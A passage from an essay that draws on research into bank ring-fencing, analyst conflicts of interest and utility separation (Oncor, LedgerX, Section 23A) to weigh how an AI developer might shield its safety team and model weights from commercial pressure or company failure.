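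Duncan and Nolan accept that their result can fail. A fence and a resolution plan are perfect substitutes if the fence neither makes a sale easier nor reduces the support needed, every extra unit of capacity is equally useful, and the authorities are certain to act. They consider that combination very unlikely. A more realistic exception is a fence that is already very tight. If further tightening only raised ρ from 0.6 to 0.65 and cut ζ from 0.5 to 0.45, it would add 0.12 to V, and a more credible plan would hardly change the case for tightening. Easing the fence could then be sensible, since each further step of separation costs more than the last. They suggest checking whether lenders charge the fenced and unfenced companies of a group different rates under stress. They would also hesitate to remove a fence on weak evidence, because a government can dismantle one quickly but may need years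 to rebuild it.

### Why firms build too little

A bank pays the full cost of its fence but bears only part of the damage if the bank fails. In the example with a 90% chance, the strong fence costs 1.0 and saves society 1.43. If the bank's owners bear 30% of the losses, they save only 0.43, which is less than the fence costs, so they won't build it voluntarily. In Duncan and Nolan's model, the gap between what banks choose and what society needs is widest where a bank's structure matters most to successful resolution. This is a strong argument for requiring fences, and it applies to any company whose failure would hurt people other than its shareholders.

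Regulators also find it hard to tell real preparation from well-written plans. Separation gives a bank more reason to do the real preparation, because it achieves more in a group that can be split up cleanly. Duncan and Nolan concede that other rules, such as regular drills or higher charges for groups with more entangled businesses, could produce similar results, but they expect these rules to need more supervision and to end up gradually recreating the ring-fence.

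The model starts when the bank fails. It could describe what happens to an AI developer's safety team or model weights in a bankruptcy, with ρ as the chance that a suitable organization takes them over. It does not cover a healthy company whose managers want the safety team to finish early.

### Rewards for what an employer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point. A worker on a fixed salary therefore puts in reasonable effort and is content to divide it as the employer asks. A bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

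Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily tell whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care went into it, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. They prove that in this case the best contract pays a fixed amount, with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the builder to give all attention to speed. They think this explains why performance pay is rarer than simpler theories predict.

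Release deadlines at an AI developer can create the same problem. Suppose an engineer has ten days to divide between finishing a product and searching the underlying model for dangerous behaviour. Each day spent on the product brings the release forward by a day, which is worth $30,000 to the company and earns the engineer a $1,000 bonus. Each day of testing saves the company $50,000 in expected losses but earns the engineer nothing, because a thorough search that finds no problem looks much like a careless one. The engineer therefore spends all ten days on the product, and the company gains $300,000 but forgoes the $500,000 that testing would have saved.

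Paying the engineer for each flaw would produce a long list of trivial flaws. *Perspectives on Regulating Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2016) describes a similar mistake that banks made before the financial crisis. They began paying middle managers for profits that a standard statistical measure rated as low-risk. The managers turned to products such as credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. These products brought in small gains but very occasionally lost enormous sums. The managers knew such losses were possible and did not always tell their superiors.

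The company could cancel the deadline bonus, or it could split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should make only one of them responsible for each task, and should put the tasks that are hardest to measure in one job and the easiest in the other, even if the two workers are equally able. The product engineer can then keep the bonus, while a separate tester receives a fixed salary. Giving the tester shares in the company would partly undo this arrangement, because the tester would then have a financial stake in the release.

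They also argue that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when performance in the main job is hard to measure, because a fixed salary does little to keep employees from more rewarding work. For the same reason, a developer should be wary of lending its testers to product teams before a launch, when visible work might win them a promotion.

This argument is a good one for giving testers separate jobs and separate pay, but not for making them an independent business. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees get fixed wages, while contractors who own the assets they work with need strong rewards for current output. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue and managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit performance pay. A testing company that depended on fees from AI developers would have to consider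 its own sales.

Splitting jobs has limits too. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer may be unable to separate speed from quality when both come from the same piece of work. A developer can have a separate tester check a finished model, but it can't assign training the model and taking care during training to different people.

The larger difficulty is that this theory assumes the employer wants both tasks done well. The executives of an AI developer may have revenue targets of their own, and they could cut the ten days of testing to two without changing anyone's salary. Separate pay would then preserve the tester's motivation to test well without protecting the time available for it. Preventing this would require limits on the executives' power over budgets, appointments and dismissals. Shareholders might not want such limits if most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other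 people, for the same reason that a bank's owners choose too weak a fence.

### What separation costs

The most obvious drawbacks of ring-fencing are duplicated staff and systems, slower decisions, and money that cannot move to where the group needs it. Pearson's *UK banking regulation*, a textbook publisher's commentary, adds that the group loses the savings from running related businesses together, though it notes that most of the criticism comes from the banks.

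Preventing units from sharing money is expensive because separate reserves must be larger in total than a shared one. If two units each have an independent 10% chance of needing $10 million in any year, a shared reserve of $10 million would be enough in 99 years out of 100. If a fence stops them from sharing, each needs its own $10 million. Similarly, chips that a developer reserves for its safety team may stand idle between tests.

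Separation can also deprive a company of information. The engineers who train a model see its odd behaviour first, and a tester in another company may never hear of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom leave out this loss because they assume that dividing up the jobs does not change what the employer knows. Their results therefore understate the drawbacks of separating safety researchers.

Finally, a protected unit may pursue its own goals. Suppose testing becomes less productive as the obvious problems run out. By the twentieth day, another day of testing saves only $10,000 in expected losses, but the delay still costs $30,000. A tester who does not bear that cost, but would be blamed for a missed flaw, has an incentive to continue. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem with workers who own the assets they use and may treat them too cautiously. The tester's work is also hard to measure,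 so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a long test reflects diligence, excessive caution or a wish for a bigger department.

Holmstrom and Milgrom see bureaucratic rules as reasonable when an employer can neither measure nor reward performance well. A fenced safety unit would probably need some rules too, such as requirements for a test plan agreed in advance and an outside audit. These rules would slow the unit down, but a unit with guaranteed funding and no external check would be hard to defend to the company that pays for it.

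### When a ring-fence is justified

Schwarcz, who advised the Vickers commission, argued in *Ring-fencing* (2013) that the benefits of protecting an activity should exceed the costs. This is most likely when the public needs the activity and nobody else can supply it. A water company easily meets this test, because its customers need water and normally have no other supplier. The case for banks is less certain because, even if their services were as important as water, customers of a failed bank could in principle go to a competitor.

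That reasoning is weaker when many banks are in trouble at once, or when customers would lose access to their money while switching banks. Schwarcz recognised that ring-fencing might also protect the financial system as a whole. But its costs and benefits would then be highly complex, and governments would have to compare them with those of other kinds of regulation. A badly designed ring-fence could make a firm less efficient and shift costs to outsiders.

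Schwarcz defines ring-fencing broadly, as legally taking a firm apart to reallocate and reduce risk. Zaring (2014), in *Ring-Fencing and Its Alternatives*, observes that this definition could apply to any enterprise and could cover merely creating a subsidiary. It therefore gives little help in deciding which functions to fence, and that decision has to rest mostly on the test of need and substitutes.

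The case for ring-fencing an AI developer's safety team depends on whether the danger is commercial pressure or the company's failure. While the company is operating, outsiders seldom have the access needed to replace the team's work on unreleased models, so there is a good case for protecting the team from commercial pressure. If the company fails and withdraws its models, much of that work is no longer needed. The case for protecting the team against the company's failure is stronger if a buyer keeps the models in use, because the buyer may not have anyone who understands their risks. A governance body is also hard to replace while the company exists, but it has little to govern after the company closes.

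Model weights fit the test less well. Customers can often switch to another developer's model, so continuity of service is a weak reason for a fence. A better reason is that nobody can reliably recall weights once others have copied them. A bankruptcy-remote entity might keep the weights from an unsuitable buyer, but creditors who had counted on selling them could lose money. Schwarcz argues in *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring* (2022) that the public benefits of such entities should clearly outweigh their drawbacks, because their use increases the risk of a financial collapse. That concern is much weaker for a company that holds only one developer's weights, and a careless sale of those weights could also do harm.

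## Statistical studies of separated units and independent risk officers

Theory gives reasons to separate the people who check a risk from the people who profit from it, but it doesn't show how much difference separation makes. Economists have tried to measure this in banking, where separate units are common and researchers can look up bond prices, bad loans and analysts' recommendations.

The main difficulty with these studies is that firms usually choose their own structure. Suppose ten cautious banks and ten reckless ones enter a crisis, and eight of the cautious banks and two of the reckless ones have a powerful risk officer. If every cautious bank loses 10% and every reckless bank loses 40%, whatever its risk officer does, then the banks with a powerful officer lose 16% on average and the others lose 34%. A researcher who compared these averages would credit the officers with saving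 18 percentage points, although they had no effect. The more convincing studies therefore use cases where a government imposed the structure, or compare the same firm at different times.

### Securities affiliates before 1933

Until the Glass-Steagall Act forced them out of the business, some American commercial banks sold new securities to investors through an internal department, and others through an affiliate, a separately incorporated company with its own capital. Kroszner and Rajan compared the two in *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995). In the version published in 1997, they note that an affiliate also had its own board of directors.

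Investors had a reason to care about the difference. A bank that has lent $5 million to a railway might learn before anybody else that the railway is in trouble. It could then help the railway issue bonds, sell them to the public and collect its $5 million from the proceeds, leaving the buyers to bear the loss. Investors who suspect a bank of doing this will pay less for all the securities it sells, including the sound ones.

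The price data fit this explanation. Internal departments underwrote securities that appeared safer, from firms that appeared better, than those of comparable affiliates, but investors paid less for them. Banks also shifted strongly towards affiliates during the 1920s, and regulation does not seem to explain the shift. Kroszner and Rajan found evidence that bank managers at the time worried about how combining lending and underwriting looked. They concluded that a bank could vouch for securities more credibly if it separated their sale from its lending, and that market pressure may lead banks to adopt the kind of separation that regulators want.

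The banks chose their own structures, so the result may reflect selection. But the most obvious kind of selection would have favoured the departments, whose securities seemed safer, and this makes the result harder to dismiss. Investors may still have known of weaknesses that the study's measures of quality missed. Affiliates also differed from departments in several ways at once, so the price gap alone cannot show how much investors valued the separate board and how much the separate capital.

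Prices also reflect only what investors believed. *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021) reports that several studies of the same era, including an earlier one by Kroszner and Rajan, rejected the claim that banks had used the combination to dupe investors. The affiliates may therefore have reduced suspicion more than actual abuse. A separate safety unit at an AI developer could similarly make customers and regulators trust its findings more without making the findings more accurate.

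### What lenders pay for the British fence

Duncan and Nolan suggested checking whether lenders charge the fenced and unfenced companies of a group different rates under stress. Erten, Neamțu and Thanassoulis (2026) did something close to this in *The ring-fencing bonus*, using confidential data on sterling repos, which are short loans secured with bonds. Most of the loans were overnight and secured with British government bonds. The same lender often dealt with several banks on the same day and on otherwise nearly identical terms, so the researchers could see which banks it charged less.

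Groups with a ring-fenced bank borrowed at rates 3.5% below the median. The difference came from the ring-fenced banks, which paid about 10% less than the median rate, while the companies outside the fence paid much the same as before. These are percentages of the interest rate, so if the median rate were 0.5% a year, a 10% discount would save a bank about £137 on an overnight loan of £100 million. Such loans carry little risk, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

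The discount grew under stress, including during the pandemic. Erten and colleagues attribute it partly to the rule that a ring-fenced bank must hold enough liquid assets on its own. The group can send cash to the bank in an emergency, but lenders can be confident that it will not drain the bank to save another company. Lenders may also have assumed that the government would rescue a ring-fenced bank first, which would lower the bank's rate without making its business safer.

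Erten and colleagues also find that a banking group cannot obtain the discount by setting up a domestic retail subsidiary on its own initiative; the law has to enforce the separation. In the 1920s, by contrast, banks built affiliates voluntarily and investors paid more for the securities they sold. The two groups of investors were relying on different promises. Bond buyers in the 1920s wanted an honest account of the borrower, and a separate company with its own board gave them some reassurance. A repo lender wants to know that cash will still be there tomorrow, and a parent can break that promise overnight unless a regulator prevents it. An AI developer that promised to fund its safety team through a bad year would be making this second kind of promise, which it too could break unless a regulator prevented it.

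### Side effects on mortgages and corporate loans

*Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) studies how the British ring-fence affected lending in ordinary times. Before the reform, a universal bank could use cheap retail deposits to fund any part of its business. Afterwards, it could use them only to fund activities inside the fence.

Their 2021 draft measures this change for the five groups that had to restructure. On average, the share of funding from retail deposits was 18 percentage points higher in the ring-fenced bank than it had been in the group before, and 45 points lower in the company outside the ring-fence. The change varied with how much business each group had that the law would exclude.

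Parliament passed the law in 2013, but it took effect only in 2019, and Chavaz and Elliott use this delay to isolate the law's effect. A one-year loan made in January 2017 would be repaid before the fence existed, so the reform should hardly have affected its terms. A four-year loan made by the same bank that month would spend about half its life on one side of the fence or the other, so the bank had to consider the cost of funding it there. If the terms of the two loans diverged, the bank's general health, other regulations and the Brexit referendum could not easily explain it, since these affected the whole bank at the same time. Chavaz and Elliott also compare loans in the same place, or to the same borrower, to account for changes in demand.

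They applied the method to British mortgages and to syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to a large company, between 2010 and 2019. A bank that gained 22 percentage points more deposit funding than another, a typical difference, charged mortgage rates that were 0.2 points lower. On a £200,000 mortgage, that is about £400 a year at first. Its share of the market for a given type of mortgage also rose by 3.3 points. The effect was larger for mortgages with longer maturities, which benefit most from stable funding. It was no larger for borrowers with small down payments, so the researchers saw no sign that the ring-fenced banks had lowered their lending standards.

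Large companies got less credit. When a bank's share of deposit funding fell by 11 percentage points, again a typical difference between banks, its syndicated loans were 6% smaller and it took part in 15% fewer of them. Credit fell more for borrowers outside Britain than for British ones.

The reform also affected lenders it did not cover. In regions where the ring-fenced groups had long been strong, the mortgage market became more concentrated. Smaller lenders there lost business, cut their rates most on riskier mortgages with small down payments, and made more of these loans. The reform may therefore have moved some risk from large banks to small ones. Chavaz and Elliott also doubt that a policy that increases the largest banks' share of the mortgage market makes those banks less important to the financial system.

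This is the best causal evidence on any corporate fence, because the law imposed the separation and the comparison is within each bank. But it covers only five groups, and both researchers worked at the Bank of England, though they wrote in their own names. They measured prices and quantities of credit, so their results are very weak evidence on whether the fence would keep deposits safe in a crisis. The researchers present the side effects as something to weigh against that benefit.

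An AI developer has no close equivalent of cheap deposits, but it does have computing power to divide. If a rule reserved a fixed share of chips for safety work, the safety team would have reason to favour tests that use a lot of computing, even if other tests were more informative. If the rule covered only the largest developers, smaller competitors might respond in ways nobody had planned. The British evidence is a good reason to look for such effects, although we can't use it to predict their size.

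### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

Other studies cover risk departments, a bank's closest equivalent to a safety team. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk departments, and combined it into an index of each department's strength and independence. One of the index's five components is whether the chief risk officer was among the bank's top executives.

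Banks that scored highly in 2006 had bought fewer mortgage-backed securities without government backing, were less active in off-balance-sheet derivatives, and had fewer bad loans when the crisis came. The version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* published in the Journal of Finance in 2013 extends the data to cover 1995 to 2010. Banks with higher scores in one period had less tail risk (exposure to unusually large losses) and a higher return on assets in the next.

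Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for selection. Their 2010 abstract describes an analysis of the years 2000 to 2008 that controls for each bank's permanent characteristics, in effect by comparing each bank with itself in other years. This would remove the false result in the example of the twenty banks, where caution never changed. The analysis also allows for the possibility that a bank tightens its controls in response to risks it has already taken. But if a new chief executive dislikes risk, appoints a stronger risk officer and sells the riskiest assets in the same year, the analysis will still wrongly attribute the fall in risk from the sale to the officer.

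Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom the chief risk officer reports to, a narrower question that matters more for a ring-fence. They started with 372 American banks and could establish the reporting line for 85 of the larger ones. The table gives their main estimates for those 85 banks, after allowing for differences in size, capital, funding and other factors.

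| Arrangement in 2006 | Number of banks | Estimated difference in share return, July 2007 to December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer reports to the board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher |
| Chief risk officer reports to the chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower |
| Chief risk officer sits among the top executives | 31 | No clear difference |
| Board has a risk committee | About 20 | 31 points lower, plus 5 points for each meeting a year |

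The average bank in this group lost 26% of its share value. Taken literally, the estimates mean that an otherwise average bank would have lost about 2% if its risk officer reported to the board and 54% if the officer reported to the chief executive. A reporting line alone is unlikely to make so much difference. The two estimates depend on seven and six banks respectively, in a calculation with sixteen explanatory variables, so a few unusual banks could have produced much of the gap.

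Some of the checks are reassuring. The pattern also appears in return on equity, which was about 10 points higher over two years for banks whose officer reported to the board and 17 points lower for those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Banks that did badly in the market turmoil of 1998 tended to do badly again ten years later, which suggests that some banks are persistently reckless. When Aebi and colleagues allowed for each bank's performance in 1998, the estimates for reporting lines barely changed. This is the closest they come to testing whether careful banks simply choose independent officers, and it covers only the 75 banks that were trading in 1998.

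They measured governance before the crisis, so a bank's losses cannot have caused its reporting line. But they concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a cautious culture, could have influenced both. To rule this out, they needed a valid statistical instrument, which here means something that pushed some banks towards a board reporting line for reasons unrelated to risk. They could not find one. Sabato also worked in risk management at Royal Bank of Scotland, and the paper's conclusion, that risk officers should rank alongside chief executives, would raise the standing of that profession.

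In Aebi and colleagues' data, a risk officer's senior title had no visible effect, while access to the board did. This seems to conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which counts a place among the top executives as a sign of strength. Both papers could be right if the title matters only when combined with other powers. For an AI developer, it is safer to assume that making the head of safety a vice-president will achieve little if the chief executive still decides what the board hears.

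### Independent directors and risk committees

Banks with a larger share of independent directors had lower returns in the crisis in every calculation that Aebi and colleagues made for the full sample or without the reporting lines, although the difference was often too small to be statistically reliable. The British rules might lead one to expect the opposite. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholder value before the crisis, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. They cite an international study of 296 financial firms by Erkens and colleagues, which found a similar result but explained it differently. In that account, independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which protected creditors at the expense of existing shareholders. By contrast, a study of about 300 American banks by Cornett and colleagues found that better governance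 went with better performance.

These directors were independent of the bank's managers, but shareholders elected them and expected a good return. That arrangement does not protect a risk officer whose advice would reduce profits. The British rules add a legal duty that directors must uphold, and a count of independent directors cannot measure its effect.

Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, but each meeting the committee held per year offset about 5 points of the difference. By these estimates, a committee had to meet seven times a year before it was associated with any benefit, and the average committee met about four times. A committee that seldom meets may give directors false comfort. Alternatively, banks with complicated businesses may be more likely both to set up a committee and to get into trouble.

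Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, favour the second kind of explanation. Many large and complex American banks had a risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act required one of every bank holding company with more than $10 billion in assets. On average, a bank's risk did not fall after it set one up. Stulz and colleagues argue that a committee can be valuable even if nobody expects it to reduce risk, because it helps the board take the amount of risk it wants. The findings of *Risk governance*, a study of stricter standards that American regulators introduced, are more positive, linking better performance to practices in which the board itself decides how much risk the bank should accept.

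These findings are compatible because better information helps directors reach their own goals, and directors who want rapid growth may use it to grow faster. If an AI developer created a safety committee with no power over releases, its board might become better informed without changing any launch dates.

The studies of risk officers may also overstate what a safety team could achieve. They measure shareholders' returns, bad loans and the risk of large losses, all of which give a bank's owners a reason to listen to a risk officer. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on outsiders, so a developer's owners may have less reason to listen to a safety team.

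### Stock analysts after the 2003 settlement

American regulators came closer to running an experiment on commercial pressure. Large investment banks employ both analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, and bankers, who earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. During the boom in internet stocks, analysts published flattering reports to please the bankers' clients. Under the Global Analyst Research Settlement of 2003, regulators punished ten of the largest investment banks, and later two more, and ordered them to separate research from investment banking. Each bank still owned both businesses, so the fence was inside a single company.

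New rules for the whole industry had begun to take effect in July 2002. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, describes both these rules and the settlement. The rules limited contact between bankers and analysts, banned pay that depended on particular banking deals, and made firms disclose how many of their ratings were favourable. The settlement imposed similar requirements, but also made firms house banking and research in separate premises and give the research department its own legal staff. The firms also paid $1.4 billion and accepted a detailed record of their misconduct, which regulators could use against them if they offended again.

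Before the rules, an underwriting relationship with a company raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by 50%. For example, a share with an otherwise even chance of a favourable rating had a 60% chance if the analyst's firm had helped to sell it. Madureira found that this effect had largely disappeared by the end of 2003. The firms in the settlement changed most and became twice as likely as others to give a share an unfavourable rating.

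This change was partly in how analysts used the ratings. They had often rated a share "hold" when they thought investors should sell, and the market had understood this. After the reforms, investors stopped treating a "hold" from the biggest firms as bad news, which suggests that these firms had begun to use the word in its ordinary sense. Smaller firms seem to have kept using "hold" to mean "sell".

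Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) report less encouraging results in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*. A business relationship no longer made a favourable rating more likely, but analysts were still reluctant to give their firm's clients an unfavourable one. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ratings became more common and less informative. Recommendations as a whole became less informative. Many firms had replaced a five-level rating scale with a three-level one, which allows less detail. Separation thus removed some of the bias, but investors also lost information, whereas Madureira's earlier paper had found no such loss.

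*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) is the most useful of the later studies. It compares each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 with the median recommendation for the same share, and counts more kinds of business relationship than earlier studies did, including bond sales and advice on mergers. The bias towards clients fell by as much as 81% at the 12 firms in the settlement, but a strong bias persisted at other large banks, which were subject only to the industry rules.

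Regulators imposed this separation, so the usual objection that careful firms choose it themselves is weaker here. Selection could still matter, because regulators targeted the largest and most conspicuous offenders rather than choosing banks at random. But analysts at both the targeted banks and the others were biased before 2003, and the bias largely stopped only at the targeted banks.

It's harder to say which part of the settlement worked. Larocque attributes the improvement to punishment, which gave the firms that had been caught more reason to avoid biased research. The industry rules contained many of the same barriers and achieved little where firms had less to fear. However, the settlement also imposed stricter separation than those rules did, at the same time as its fines and publicity. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) point out that the reforms of these years changed analysts'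 pay, the content of their reports and their role in share sales at about the same time, so researchers cannot attribute the results to any one change.

The remaining bias at the punished firms came from analysts hired before the settlement. Analysts hired later showed none, whereas new analysts at the other banks were biased too. Larocque takes this as evidence of a change in culture, hiring or training. The bias at the punished firms had gone by 2009, so a study of only the first year or two would have underestimated the effect. An AI developer that fenced off an existing safety team might likewise have to wait several years, and recruit new people, before the team behaved differently.

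### Pressure that goes around the fence

The settlement controlled ordinary recommendations, but analysts found other ways to signal enthusiasm. After 2003, many began to name "top picks", the shares they liked best. According to *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, these are more likely than other recommended shares to belong to clients of the firm's investment bankers, but they are also better investments on average. The poor picks are more likely to reflect the firm's business aims, and professional investors can spot them while small investors cannot.

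The hope of a better job can also bias analysts. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the profits of banks, including banks that might one day employ them. The analysts were relatively optimistic about a possible employer in their first forecast of the year, which flatters the bank, and relatively pessimistic in their last, which gives the bank an easy target to beat. They did not treat other banks this way. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

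Barriers inside a firm cannot stop employees from thinking about their next job. Safety researchers have few possible employers and may hope to work for one whose models they now criticise, which would give them an incentive to soften that criticism. Fixed pay and protection from dismissal would not remove this incentive. Limits on moving to a product team, or to a developer the researcher has recently assessed, would address it more directly but would make the job less attractive.

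### The end of the settlement

The settlement's barriers no longer apply. On 5 December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed, at the firms' request, to end the remaining undertakings, subject to a court's approval (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The court has since approved this, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 2241 now governs research at the remaining firms from the settlement and more than 250 others.

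Rule 2241 keeps much of the separation. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business. The main requirement lost is that a chaperone attend every communication between the two sides. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in the Wall Street Journal that removing this requirement could corrupt analysts again. Cook replied that the settlement had always been meant to be temporary and had not prevented misconduct. Cook noted that FINRA had taken action against several of the settlement's own firms after their analysts improperly sought a role in a share sale. Cook also cites a decline in research on smaller companies as a reason to review the rules, but accepts that the decline has several causes.

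Cook is defending FINRA's own rules, and the evidence on them is mixed. Larocque and colleagues found that the industry-wide rules of 2002 and 2003, from which Rule 2241 descends, had largely failed at the banks that had not been punished. But their data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, and FINRA has since strengthened the rules. The bias at the punished firms had also vanished by the end of the study, and if the cause was a lasting change in whom they hire, the chaperones may have become unnecessary. Researchers could repeat Larocque's comparison over the next few years to see whether analysts' judgement stays independent once most of the original restrictions have gone.

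### Why these methods cannot measure rare catastrophes

All these studies measure frequent events. Analysts issue thousands of recommendations and banks make thousands of loans, so a modest change in behaviour shows up in the averages. But the disasters that would justify ring-fencing a safety team or a set of model weights may happen once or never.

Suppose a developer without a fence has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a fence would halve it. Observing ten developers for five years gives 50 company-years. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time is about 61% (0.99^50) if none of the developers has a fence and about 78% (0.995^50) if all of them do. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be the most likely outcome in both cases, and would provide almost no evidence about whether the fences worked, even if they had halved the risk.

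Banks provide more data, but less than their number suggests, because the 85 banks that Aebi and colleagues studied all went through the same crisis, which began in the American housing market. A risk officer who distrusted mortgages would have looked very effective in 2008 but might not have helped against a cyberattack or a run on deposits. Measures of tail risk have a similar weakness, because researchers must estimate them from severe losses that are common enough to count, then assume that whatever reduces those losses also reduces the ones that have never happened.

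The work on analysts suggests that it is more practical to measure the quality of judgement directly than to wait for investors to suffer heavy losses. Larocque and colleagues checked whether analysts with a conflict of interest rated the same share more generously than analysts without one. An AI developer could let outside testers examine a model with the same access as its own safety team, and compare the two sets of findings before and after it changed the team's reporting line or pay. If the internal team regularly rated the model as safer, and the gap closed after the change, that would be good evidence that the change had reduced commercial pressure. The comparison would not reveal dangers that both groups had missed, just as a comparison with the median analyst could not have shown that the whole profession was too optimistic about internet stocks.

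## Fences tested by crisis or by their owners

Rare disasters provide too little data for statistical analysis, but a single case can show how a fence works when somebody has a strong reason to cross it. The eight cases below come from electricity, derivatives, banking and property. We compare them by what the fence protected, who had the power to open it, what happened under stress, and what explains the result.

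### Oncor and its bankrupt parent

Oncor runs the largest electricity network in Texas, which delivers power to more than 3.3 million homes and businesses. In October 2007 a group of private equity firms bought its parent, TXU, mostly with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. The state's utility regulator approved the takeover in January 2008, on conditions the buyers had accepted.

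Under the conditions in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order on Rehearing*, Oncor and a new holding company directly above it each needed a board of at least nine people, most of them independent of both the group and its new owners. Directors of the group's power-generation or retail companies could not sit on either board. Only Oncor's board could set its dividends, and until the end of 2012 these could not exceed the company's net income since the takeover. Oncor could not lend to the group, borrow from it, share a credit line with it or pledge assets for its debts. Its name, logo and headquarters also had to differ from the group's.

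The regulator also capped Oncor's debt at the share of capital it assumed when setting electricity prices, which was then 60%. This cap limited dividends too. If Oncor had $6 billion of debt and $4 billion of equity, for example, it would be exactly at the limit. Paying its parent $500 million more than it had earned would cut its equity to $3.5 billion and raise its debt to 63% of its capital, so the board would have to refuse.

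Energy Future Holdings and most of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in April 2014, but Oncor did not. At the time of the filing, the group owed Oncor about $129 million for delivering electricity, and Oncor had collected $127 million by September 2015, according to its *Prospectus* of that month. An outside shareholder had bought 19.75% of Oncor in 2008 and had no reason to let the parent drain it. By 2017 Oncor had about $7 billion of debt of its own, and seven of its twelve directors were independent, as its eventual buyer Sempra told investors. The parent owned 80% of Oncor but, according to the Star-Telegram, held only two of its then eleven board seats.

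The fence did not remove every link. Companies in the bankrupt group still provided a quarter of Oncor's revenue in 2014, and Oncor recovered what they owed it because the bankruptcy court let them pay. The parent had also found a way to use Oncor without touching its assets, by borrowing against its value. The credit-rating agency Moody's thought the fence was "beginning to show signs of pressure" and gave Oncor a negative outlook, as reported in the Dallas Observer's *Will the Firewall Protecting Oncor From Its Basketcase Parent Company Keep It From Getting Burned?*

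Another danger was that the bankruptcy court would merge Oncor's assets and debts with the group's, but it never did. The regulator later credited a "robust ring fence" with keeping Oncor out of proceedings that had lasted more than three years (Public Utility Commission of Texas), though it was praising its own rules. Oncor was also a profitable monopoly, and the parent's creditors had good reason to keep it healthy because their stake was worth billions of dollars.

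The fence also survived attempts to weaken it during the bankruptcy. Curriden (2018), in *EFH, Oncor, Vistra*, reports that two deals collapsed after disputes with state regulators. One bidder, NextEra Energy, wanted the right to appoint and remove Oncor's directors, and the regulator rejected its bid in 2017. Sempra then accepted a majority-independent board and bought the stake in 2018. The regulator's power to refuse a new owner probably mattered as much as the original conditions, because a buyer could otherwise have removed them.

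### LedgerX and the collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, after its sister trading firm, Alameda, used billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. More than 130 companies in the group filed for bankruptcy. LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange and clearinghouse that FTX had bought a year earlier, was one of the few that did not.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had supervised LedgerX since 2017. In *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture*, the agency's chairman, Behnam (2022), said that LedgerX had to keep customers' property separate from its own, hold enough capital to cover up to a year of operating costs, and have an independent accountant audit its digital assets every year. Outside custodians held the cash and digital assets. After FTX collapsed, it reported that LedgerX had more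 cash than all the bankrupt companies in the group combined.

LedgerX had also agreed to offer only fully collateralised contracts, as a CFTC commissioner explained in Blockworks' *CFTC Commissioner*. Customers had to deposit in advance the most they could lose. If a customer lost a $10,000 bet on the price of bitcoin, LedgerX already held the money and did not have to cover the loss with its own capital or other customers' funds.

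Behnam told senators that FTX's other companies were "not able to pierce through LedgerX and take customer money", according to Tiber Creek Group's *Senate Ag FTX Collapse Hearing* (2022). His statement does not show that anyone at FTX tried. He was speaking less than a month after the collapse and asking Congress to give the CFTC more power over cryptocurrency markets. Still, customers elsewhere in the group lost access to their money while LedgerX's customers did not, which is good evidence for the rules.

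The same separation had a drawback for the regulator. The CFTC had authority to examine LedgerX but not the rest of FTX, and Behnam said the agency had no insight into how those other companies treated their customers. Similarly, outsiders who inspected only an AI developer's fenced safety unit could find it in good order and miss a serious problem elsewhere in the company.

### The Federal Reserve's exemptions from Section 23A

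Since 1933, Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act has restricted dealings between American banks and their sister companies, or affiliates. It limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate to 10% of the bank's capital, requires collateral, and bars the bank from buying an affiliate's low-quality assets. The aim is to protect insured deposits and stop affiliates from sharing the government support that banks receive. After Congress repealed the Glass-Steagall separation in 1999, Section 23A became the main barrier between deposits and trading.

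Until 2010 only the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors could grant exemptions, which had to serve the public interest and be consistent with the law's purposes. *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank* (Omarova, 2011) examined the letters in which the Board granted them between 1996 and 2010.

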